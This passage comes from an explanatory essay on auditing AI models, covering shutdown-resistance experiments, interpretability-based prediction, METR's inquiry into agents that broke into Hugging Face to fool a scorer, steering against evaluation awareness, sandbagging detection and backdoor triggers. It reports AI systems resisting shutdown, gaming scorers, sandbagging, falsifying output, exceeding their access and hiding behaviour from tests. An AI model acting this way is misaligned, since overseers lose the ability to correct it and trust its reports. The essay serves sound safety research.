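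Google DeepMind's interpretability team used this method in 2025 on an apparent case of AI systems resisting shutdown. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, had given models a series of math problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut down their computer. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, which looked like a drive for self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes what happened when the team put Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar situation and varied it, with 1,000 runs of each version:

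| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| Also told that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The team counted any action other than immediately requesting the next problem as a failure to comply, even trying to save answers first. Gemini's 7% compliance rate therefore does not mean that it attempted sabotage in the other 93% of runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs on each of the last three versions.

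The team concluded that Gemini was unsure which of two instructions to prioritize. Its written reasoning is consistent with this, since whenever it had received the advance instruction and still didn't comply, it wrote that it needed to finish the task or avoid losing its progress. The threat of being wiped tests the rival explanation, self-preservation, which should produce more resistance when the stakes are higher. But that test depends on Gemini believing the threat, and in 89% of the runs where it disobeyed the advance instruction, it questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

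The diagnosis required no access to Gemini's activations, but one of the edits changed two things at once. It gave shutdown priority and also told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because Gemini had sometimes done nothing, apparently as a way of accepting the shutdown. The added instruction to keep requesting problems may account for some of the rise from 84% to 100%.

Ambiguous instructions also don't explain every model's resistance to shutdown. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Palisade's stricter instructions reduced resistance in most models, but Grok 4's resistance rate rose from 93% to 97%. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording and found it less effective than DeepMind's own. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) covers a later study in which models disabled other models' shutdown mechanisms.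 Song, whose team ran the study, told Fortune that the prompts did not stress the importance of completing a task.

A reader of the Google DeepMind post raised a deeper objection. A model might work out that it can't finish its task if it is shut down, and resist for that reason unless a clear instruction overrides the conclusion. Safety researchers worry about this kind of reasoning because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. One of the researchers replied that resisting for the sake of an assigned task is different from wanting to survive in general, and that the experiments gave little evidence of the latter. Both descriptions fit the results in the table. Testing a standing instruction to put shutdown first across many unrelated situations could help distinguish them. The instruction should work if the model only adopts the goals people give it, but could fail if the model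 has a lasting goal of its own.

### Scoring explanations by what they predict

An explanation that correctly identifies the cause of a behavior should help people predict what will happen when that cause changes. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) uses this principle to test tools that read a model's activations. It defines an explanation as a claim about behavior that an experiment can check, and excludes accounts of the model's internal computation or training data.

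The study first looked for puzzling behavior in ordinary use by sampling 30 responses from each target model to each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged unexpected behavior, and an investigating agent then made about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt and measured how often the behavior occurred after each one. Each investigation cost about $1.90, not counting the cost of running the target.

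In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min". The function added a random number to "min", so its results could exceed "max", but Gemma described "max" as the upper limit in 26 of 30 responses. The names caused this mistake, since Gemma made it in only one of 30 responses after the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

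Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into questions for a second model, the predictor. It saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behavior's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, the researchers used only edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. In some conditions, the predictor could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The table gives the chance that each predictor ranked an edit that mattered above one that did not, over 1,294 questions about Gemma:

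| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini considerably worse at predicting. The result was the same for a second target model and for different numbers of tool calls. Karvonen also led the development of activation oracles, so the result can't be attributed to an outsider misusing the tools.

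The tools' output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behavior, but almost never connected them. The autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for only three of the 479 edits that changed Gemma's behavior. In one misleading case, Gemma filled in the name of a video channel that the user never mentioned, copying it from the default settings of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were full of famous streamers, so the predictor attributed the name to Gemma choosing a celebrity and predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

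The same kinds of tools had helped auditors find planted behaviors. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this success to the traces that narrow training leaves in activations. The cause of a natural behavior is usually something in the prompt, which the predictor can already read.

This result doesn't cover the tools' strongest use, which is suppressing a feature to see whether the behavior stops. The predictors could read activations but not change them, because steering would come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The result also covers only behavior that occurred in at least 30% of responses and had a cause that an edited prompt could isolate. For such behavior, an auditor should edit the prompt instead of relying on these tools.

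### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

Real incidents are harder to diagnose than a chatbot's mistakes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to establish why in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

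The triggering conditions are fairly clear. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and agents could leave messages for one another in a shared software store, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Roughly 1,200 agents used this channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The motive is less obvious. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, published in July, gave OpenAI's account that the agents were trying to steal solutions. METR concluded instead that the agents had already worked out how to produce the required answers, but believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. METR inferred that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts, so the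 agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

METR's figures come from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned getting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 mentioned solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. The main motive was information about the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30.

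METR calls its answers preliminary. The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail, and they believe the two main motives were often hard to tell apart. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. The model made errors that they discovered late, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators. The agents also falsified some command output in about 7% of the transcripts, although every case METR found was a small, obvious test. METR had stronger evidence that agents often recognized their actions as outside the task, because the agents wrote this in their reasoning.

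OpenAI had withdrawn the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents, so the investigators could not run it. They therefore couldn't test the motive by telling new agents that nobody would read their transcripts and seeing whether they still attacked. The agreed scope also excluded how the behavior arose in training, although The Decoder reports that METR had called for investigations that address this. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access given to the NTSB, which investigates American plane crashes.

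Anthropic ran such tests on its own models after Claude got into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. Anthropic first reported that Claude had apparently thought its targets were simulated, because Claude had repeatedly written this in its reasoning. It later withdrew that explanation. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

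Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Activation analyses gave only weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state. A search of the training data found no single root cause, though more alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. The edited reruns provided the most decisive evidence.

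Anthropic's reversal is a reason to be cautious about METR's conclusion, which also rests largely on what agents wrote. But the agents at OpenAI had less to gain from misstating their motives, because they openly described trying to cheat, while Mythos 5's claims about a simulation excused its behavior.

### Evidence that other people will accept

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in a 2025 post that evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral to be legible to other people. For example, suppose a tool that examines the invoice agent's internals indicates that it intends to defraud the company, but the agent has never made a bad payment. To act on this, managers would have to trust the tool, the label on the feature and the people who interpreted it, and they couldn't tell the finding from a false alarm.

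A bad action alone doesn't prove bad intent. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which alarming behavior had a more innocent explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 appeared to deceive a user by inventing search results, but it had mistaken the real results for an attempt to plant instructions. The post distinguishes misalignment, where a model knows that it is violating the user's intent, from a mistake, where it causes harm without realizing it. The right fix depends on which one occurred. If an agent deletes monitoring code because it is confused, a filter that requires approval for deletions should be enough, but an agent that is trying to escape monitoring will look for a way around the filter.

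The post's evidence is still mostly behavioral. In its main example, Kimi K2 Thinking bypassed a code check in 13% of runs instead of fixing the errors the check found. Kimi did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding work. When researchers let it choose how closely a reviewer would look at the result, it never picked the narrower review more often after bypassing the check. The post concludes that the laziness was real but finds no substantial evidence of misalignment, and it cautions that Kimi might have recognized the test or misunderstood the choice.

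Researchers who study model internals reply that some questions have no such test. An auditor may want to know whether a model behaved well because it silently recognized an evaluation, and there may be no prompt edit that isolates that recognition. Karvonen and colleagues argue that auditors could trust internal evidence in these cases if the tools first proved reliable on questions with known answers. That would answer much of the legibility objection, since people routinely accept instruments they don't understand once the instruments have a good record. The tools do not yet have such a record, because they did not improve predictions in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment.

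Internal tools might instead suggest hypotheses, which investigators would then test against the agent's behavior. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that investigators now get most of their hypotheses from written reasoning, and will need another source if that reasoning becomes less readable. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that hypotheses are the bottleneck. They took four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behavior, and gave two older Claude models only a description of each behavior. In every case, both models named that cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. An auditor of the invoice agent could probably guess just as easily that the agent treated silence as approval. It would be harder to show that this explanation is right and that the alternative, that the deadline outweighed the warning, is wrong.

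## Ways to combine search and explanation

Some researchers combine search and explanation because each can supply something the other lacks. Search produces actual failures that anyone can check, but it needs a signal that it is getting closer to one, and it seldom reveals the cause. A model's internals can provide that signal and suggest a cause, but they can also mislead, and they reflect only what the model is computing on its current input. Researchers have used internals to guide searches and to make tests more realistic. They have also randomly perturbed internals to bring out hidden behavior, and used search to check explanations.

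### Weighted Ensemble sampling

Weighted Ensemble sampling, which Liu and colleagues adapted in October 2026 from simulations of molecules, uses internal states to guide a search. It estimates how often a model's response to one fixed prompt will be a failure. Plain sampling finishes every response it starts, and nearly all of them are harmless. Weighted Ensemble sampling stops at intervals to copy some of the half-finished responses and drop others:

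1. Start N responses, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Let the model write the next few tokens of each response.
3. Group responses that have similar internal states.
4. Give every group the same number of places. Fill each group's places by drawing from its members at random, in proportion to their weights and with repeats allowed.
5. Divide the group's total weight equally among its places.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the responses are nearly complete, let the model finish them, and add up the weights of those that are failures.

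Suppose there are eight responses of equal weight, six in an ordinary group and two in an unusual one. Each group gets four places, so responses in the unusual group are copied. The ordinary group's total weight is 6/8, so each of its places has a weight of 3/16. The unusual group's total weight is 2/8, so each of its places has a weight of 1/16. If one response in the unusual group then ends in failure, it adds 1/16 to the estimate, instead of the 1/8 it would have added without copying. The tester doesn't need to know which group is dangerous, because any group that few responses reach gets a larger share of the places than its share of the weight.

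The estimate is unbiased because the model writes every token with its usual probabilities and each group keeps its total weight. Liu and colleagues prove that this holds for any grouping, even a random one. A bad grouping makes individual estimates vary more but does not change their average over many runs.

Liu and colleagues group by internal states early on, when the text is too short for a judge to score usefully, and later switch to the judge's score. They tested this on a very small model that writes children's stories. For one opening, the story turned toxic about 1.24 times in 100,000. The gain in the table is the number of plain samples needed for a given precision, divided by the number that Weighted Ensemble sampling needed:

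| How the method grouped responses | Runs that found no failure | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states from layer 4, then score | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Internal states from layer 3 and the last layer, then score | 5.9% | 2.02 |
| Internal states from layer 3 only, then score | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Score only | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| At random | 91.2% | 0.18 |

Each run used 14,336 samples, and plain sampling with that many would find no failures about 84% of the time. With a good internal signal, the method nearly always found a failure, but it only doubled the precision per sample, and the standard deviation of its best estimates was still larger than the probability being estimated. The method needed 2.6 times as many samples as plain sampling when it used the score alone, and 5.6 times as many when it used random groups. The results also depended heavily on the choice of layer, and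 a tester with a new model would not know in advance which layer to use. Liu and colleagues found the last layer, averaged over all tokens so far, comparatively reliable.

Another experiment tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests. For three categories of request, the estimates were off by 14–26% when internal states guided the early stages and by 32–61% with the score alone. Harmful answers occurred in 0.25–3.8% of responses, so the results are weak evidence about very rare failures.

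A tester can also reuse the responses if the definition of failure changes. When Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story, two rival methods that had tuned their samples to the old definition underestimated the new probability by about 60%. The versions guided by internal states were within about 2% of it.

Weighted Ensemble sampling copies only text that the model wrote, so it can't count failures that no text could produce, as splitting on activations can. But it varies only the model's choice of words. To cover the invoice agent's whole failure, a tester would also need the simulator to randomly choose the invoice, the due date and the register's response during each run.

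### Steering a model to act as if deployed

A guided search still can't find a failure that the agent avoids whenever it recognizes a test. In 2025, Hua and colleagues proposed steering a model to act as if it were deployed. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, rebuilt the steering vector from the same 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair resembles real use, with a line such as "You are talking to a real user", and the other mentions an AI evaluator. The vector is the average difference between the model's activations at the last token of each prompt, real user minus evaluator. Adding it pushes the model toward treating the situation as real rather than as a test, and subtracting it does the reverse.

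The direction distinguished real conversations from test questions better than chance in all six open models studied. But it barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to say it was being tested, and in most of the models it did no better than a random direction. Steering toward evaluation made models mention tests more often. Steering toward deployment could hardly reduce these mentions, because the models almost never made them without steering. The experiment shows that the direction can influence what a model says, but it doesn't show that steering makes the model behave as it would in real use.

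*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) measures behavior more directly, using a model that outputs a special marker when a prompt looks like an evaluation. Stating in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker on every dataset, and worked better than steering vectors. A tester could therefore try the statement first, since it is easy to add and needs no access to the model's internals. However, it may work less well on a model that deliberately conceals its behavior, because such a model could treat the statement as false.

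Anthropic has used steering on its own models since 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* covers long audits and honeypots (scenarios that appear to offer a chance to misbehave unobserved). In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn describes how Anthropic picked features that had grown stronger during alignment training, including one for fake or suspicious content, and steered against some of them. The steered model behaved more like the earlier Sonnet 4. Some of Sonnet 4.5's apparent improvement over Sonnet 4 may therefore have come from recognizing tests.

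Steering also changed the behavior of later models, though usually not by much. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing that model's evaluation awareness modestly increased certain kinds of misbehavior. The outside summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports that suppressing this awareness in Claude Mythos Preview made the model cooperate more with misuse and harmful instructions but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. These experiments begin to provide the measurement that cheema found missing for Mythos 5.2.

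#### Whether steering reveals misbehavior or causes it

If a steered model misbehaves more, it may have been suppressing the behavior before, or the steering may have caused it. The second explanation is plausible because *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that a vector derived from one narrow task can make a model misbehave broadly. The steered model's harmful answers were more coherent and easier to act on than those from a model fine-tuned to misbehave.

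*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* splits the direction that separates tests from deployment into a part that tracks whether the model recognizes the situation and a part that tracks which action it selects. An auditor who steers along the action part might make the invoice agent pay a fraudster without changing whether it recognizes the test.

A control vector can help tell these explanations apart. *SteerCheck* (2026) examines controls made from the same examples as the real vector, but with the signs flipped at random, so that "real user minus evaluator" becomes "evaluator minus real user" in some pairs. If misbehavior rises from 2% to 6% with the real vector and to 5% with the control, most of the increase probably has nothing to do with recognizing tests. But this control may keep part of the original direction. If each of 16 pairs is flipped at random, one sign outnumbers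 the other by about three on average, which leaves about a fifth of the average difference in place. An auditor can avoid this by flipping exactly eight of the 16.

Damage from steering can also hide misbehavior. Heidari and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B gave empty responses at some steering strengths, and an oracle that checks only for forbidden actions would count an empty response as good behavior. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) proposes 11 measures of such damage, including measures of fluency, relevance to the instruction, factual knowledge and social bias.

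Steering a model may reveal to it that it is being tested. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that models trained to notice steering detected up to 95.5% of steering vectors for concepts absent from their training, with no false alarms on ordinary runs. The training did not help them resist steering, and it made them easier to steer on a test of factual questions. Ordinary models lack this training, but one that did notice steering would have good reason to think it was being tested.

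### Adding noise

Steering requires a direction, whereas noise injection (also called fuzzing, though it does not mutate inputs) changes a model's weights or activations at random. Noise usually makes a model perform worse. But if the model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, the noise may disrupt this behavior before it damages the model's actual ability, and the model's score may rise. Tice and colleagues reported in 2024 that noise sometimes raised the scores of sandbagging models, while models that were not sandbagging tended to get worse. This suggested that an auditor could detect sandbagging without knowing how it worked.

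Later results were weaker. After the sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues added noise to Cedar and Oak, the two sandbagging models, and calculated

improvement ratio = (best accuracy at any noise level) / (accuracy without noise).

The ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they were not. A model that scores 50% without noise would reach 54.7% in the first case and 51.9% in the second. The spreads were 0.116 and 0.076, so the two groups overlapped heavily. If these are standard deviations and the ratios follow a bell curve, a cutoff of 1.1 would flag 48% of the sandbagged tasks and 21% of the others, so a flag would slightly more than double the odds of sandbagging. Even a harmless model's ratio can exceed 1, because the best of many noisy scores includes some luck. The ratio was about 2 for models that had only been told to underperform,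 so these easiest cases make the method look better than it is.

Noise has not been much better at exposing secrets. Cywiński and colleagues tried it at different layers and strengths on their three secret-keeping models, and it did not significantly improve the auditor's success on any of them. Making the models' word choices more random, which requires no access to their internals, helped slightly. In *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, Roger calls noise "surprisingly ineffective" in one experiment on 100 test problems, but suspects that better algorithms could make it much more effective.

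Other ways of disturbing a model work better. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Qwen3 models, whose Chinese developer trained them to censor politically sensitive topics. This is a more natural test than most because nobody planted the behavior for an experiment. The most reliable methods were having the model continue plain text outside the chat format, putting truthful example exchanges before the question, and training the model to be honest about unrelated subjects. Across ten answers to each question, one model revealed 26% of the relevant facts before honesty training and 73% after.

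Even unrelated chat examples made the answers more honest. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some of these methods work by impairing a model's ability to hide information rather than by encouraging honesty. Noise injection also relies on this impairment, but ordinary text and training seem to produce it more reliably.

A more targeted alternative is to find the computation that leads a model to underperform deliberately and intervene there. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) proposes that early layers write the intention to sandbag along one direction in the residual stream, which a later layer reads when choosing the answer. The paper designs two interventions based on this account and tests them on sandbagging planted in three small open models.

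A model may detect noise in its activations as well as steering. In *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed models' activations at one sentence, either by adding noise or by dropping some of the values. Models could locate the disturbed sentence and learn to tell the two disturbances apart, and some could tell them apart without training.

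### Turning explanations into tests

A model's internals can also suggest a hypothesis for a search to test. In AuditBench, for example, a feature for AI governance led the investigator to ask about AI policy, which exposed the planted behavior.

Anthropic used features in a similar way on Claude Mythos Preview, according to the outside summary *White-Box Interpretability*. An automated pipeline flagged training transcripts in which a feature's activation was in its top 1%, and this revealed cases of manipulation and security bypass. In one transcript, a feature for guilt and shame was active while the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. Anthropic also found that positive emotions reduced deliberation and made destructive actions more common. Testers could check this surprising result without steering, by varying the tone of the user's messages over many tasks and counting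 destructive actions.

A good test for the invoice agent is one where competing explanations predict different behavior. Suppose one auditor thinks that when a deadline is close, the agent treats a register that returns nothing as approval, and another thinks the agent has doubts but pays anyway to meet the deadline. The tester could make the register return nothing on the day a bill is due and ask the agent only to list the accounts it has verified, not to pay anyone. The first explanation predicts that the agent will list the fraudster's account, while the second predicts that it will leave the account out, because a false entry would not help it pay on time. A hundred runs would cost $10. The agent could still confuse the result by lying about its checks, so the tester should also compare its activations in the two situations.

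Once a tester has found a failure, they can generalize it into a category and search again. The invoice failure becomes "a check returns nothing, a deadline is close, and the check would have caught a problem". If the agent has five other checks that can time out, and the log records each step toward a failure, a fuzzer would need about 300 runs for each check, or 1,500 runs in total, which would cost $150. The tester uses the explanation to choose which conditions to broaden. If someone had tampered with the training data to favor one fraudster, searching the other checks would probably find nothing, and the tester should vary the payee instead.

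Anthropic has done something similar with failures found by exploring many simulated workplaces. Its examples include agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabeled a transcript and coached a human proxy. Describing such cases concretely lets other developers measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. In an earlier Anthropic scenario, models resorted to blackmail. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original tests. Progress on a published scenario may not extend to the wider category of failure, which is a reason to keep generating new scenarios.

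### What an unreliable clue is worth

How much an internal clue helps depends on how long the tester relies on it. Suppose a tester of the invoice agent has already discovered that silent registers cause trouble and makes the register silent in every run. The rest of the example depends on these assumptions:

- The agent has one fault, which also requires a forged invoice and a bill due that day. Each has an independent one-in-100 chance, so one run in 10,000 fails.
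- The log does not record the agent's unchecked payments to genuine suppliers, so the search has no further near misses to follow.
- Runs are independent and cost ten cents each, and the oracle makes no mistakes.
- An auditor has found a feature that is strong on a tenth of invoices. There is a 50% chance that the feature is relevant, in which case all the failures are in that tenth and one run in 1,000 there fails. Otherwise that tenth contains no failures, but the unrestricted search still finds one in 10,000 runs.
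- Finding the feature and using it to select invoices costs nothing.

With n runs, an unrestricted search finds the failure with probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. A search that uses only the invoices selected by the feature finds it with probability ½(1 − 0.999ⁿ). The last column shows what happens if the tester relies on the feature for at most 2,200 runs and then returns to the full range of invoices:

| Runs | Cost | Search alone | Feature only | Feature first, then search |
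|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100 | 9.5% | 31.6% | 31.6% |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | 63.2% | 50.0% | 74.5% |
| 30,000 | $3,000 | 95.0% | 50.0% | 96.6% |

Using the feature to select invoices more than triples the chance of finding the failure in 1,000 runs, but over 10,000 runs, testing only selected invoices is less likely to find it than ignoring the feature. The best time to switch to unrestricted runs is after about 2,200 runs without a failure. By then, the chance that the feature is relevant has fallen from one in two to about one in ten, so the next run on a selected invoice has about a 1/10 × 1/1,000 chance of finding the failure, the same as an unrestricted run.

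Used this way, the feature is worth about 3,700 extra runs to a tester who can do at least 2,200. At ten cents a run, that is only $370, which would not pay for much of an interpretability researcher's time. If each run cost $10, as it might for a slow agent or a robot, the feature would be worth $37,000. Internal clues are therefore most valuable when runs are expensive and the search has no better feedback.

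### When the signal becomes a target

A common objection to combining the methods is that optimizing against an internal signal may make it unreliable. The severity depends on what the tester optimizes. If a search only chooses inputs that strongly activate a feature, some may do so for irrelevant reasons. This wastes runs but doesn't create false failures, as long as the oracle evaluates the agent's actions and not the feature.

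Training the model against the signal is more dangerous, because it may remove the signal and leave the behavior. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) demonstrates this with a method for finding a secret trigger phrase in a fine-tuned model by examining only its weights. The method can often rank one of the phrase's tokens first in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. But an attacker who knew which statistic the auditor would use could suppress it during training without weakening the backdoor.

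Auditors often judge whether a probe's score is high by comparing it with scores on ordinary conversations. Taylor and colleagues point out that if a model also produced suspicious activations in those conversations, its test scores would look normal.

A developer who never trains on the signal may still weaken it by repeatedly fixing the faults it reveals. Suppose a model has ten faults and a feature reveals eight of them. After the developer fixes those eight, the feature detects neither of the remaining two, so its failure to detect a fault is no longer evidence that the model is safe. The same can happen over several versions of a model if the developer keeps releasing whichever version appears safest according to the feature.

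Developers can limit the problem by keeping some internal checks out of both training and the choice of which version to release. They can also reserve part of the testing budget for a search that ignores internal signals, as the tester of the invoice agent does after 2,200 runs. They can then use the failures this search finds to measure how often the internal checks miss a fault.
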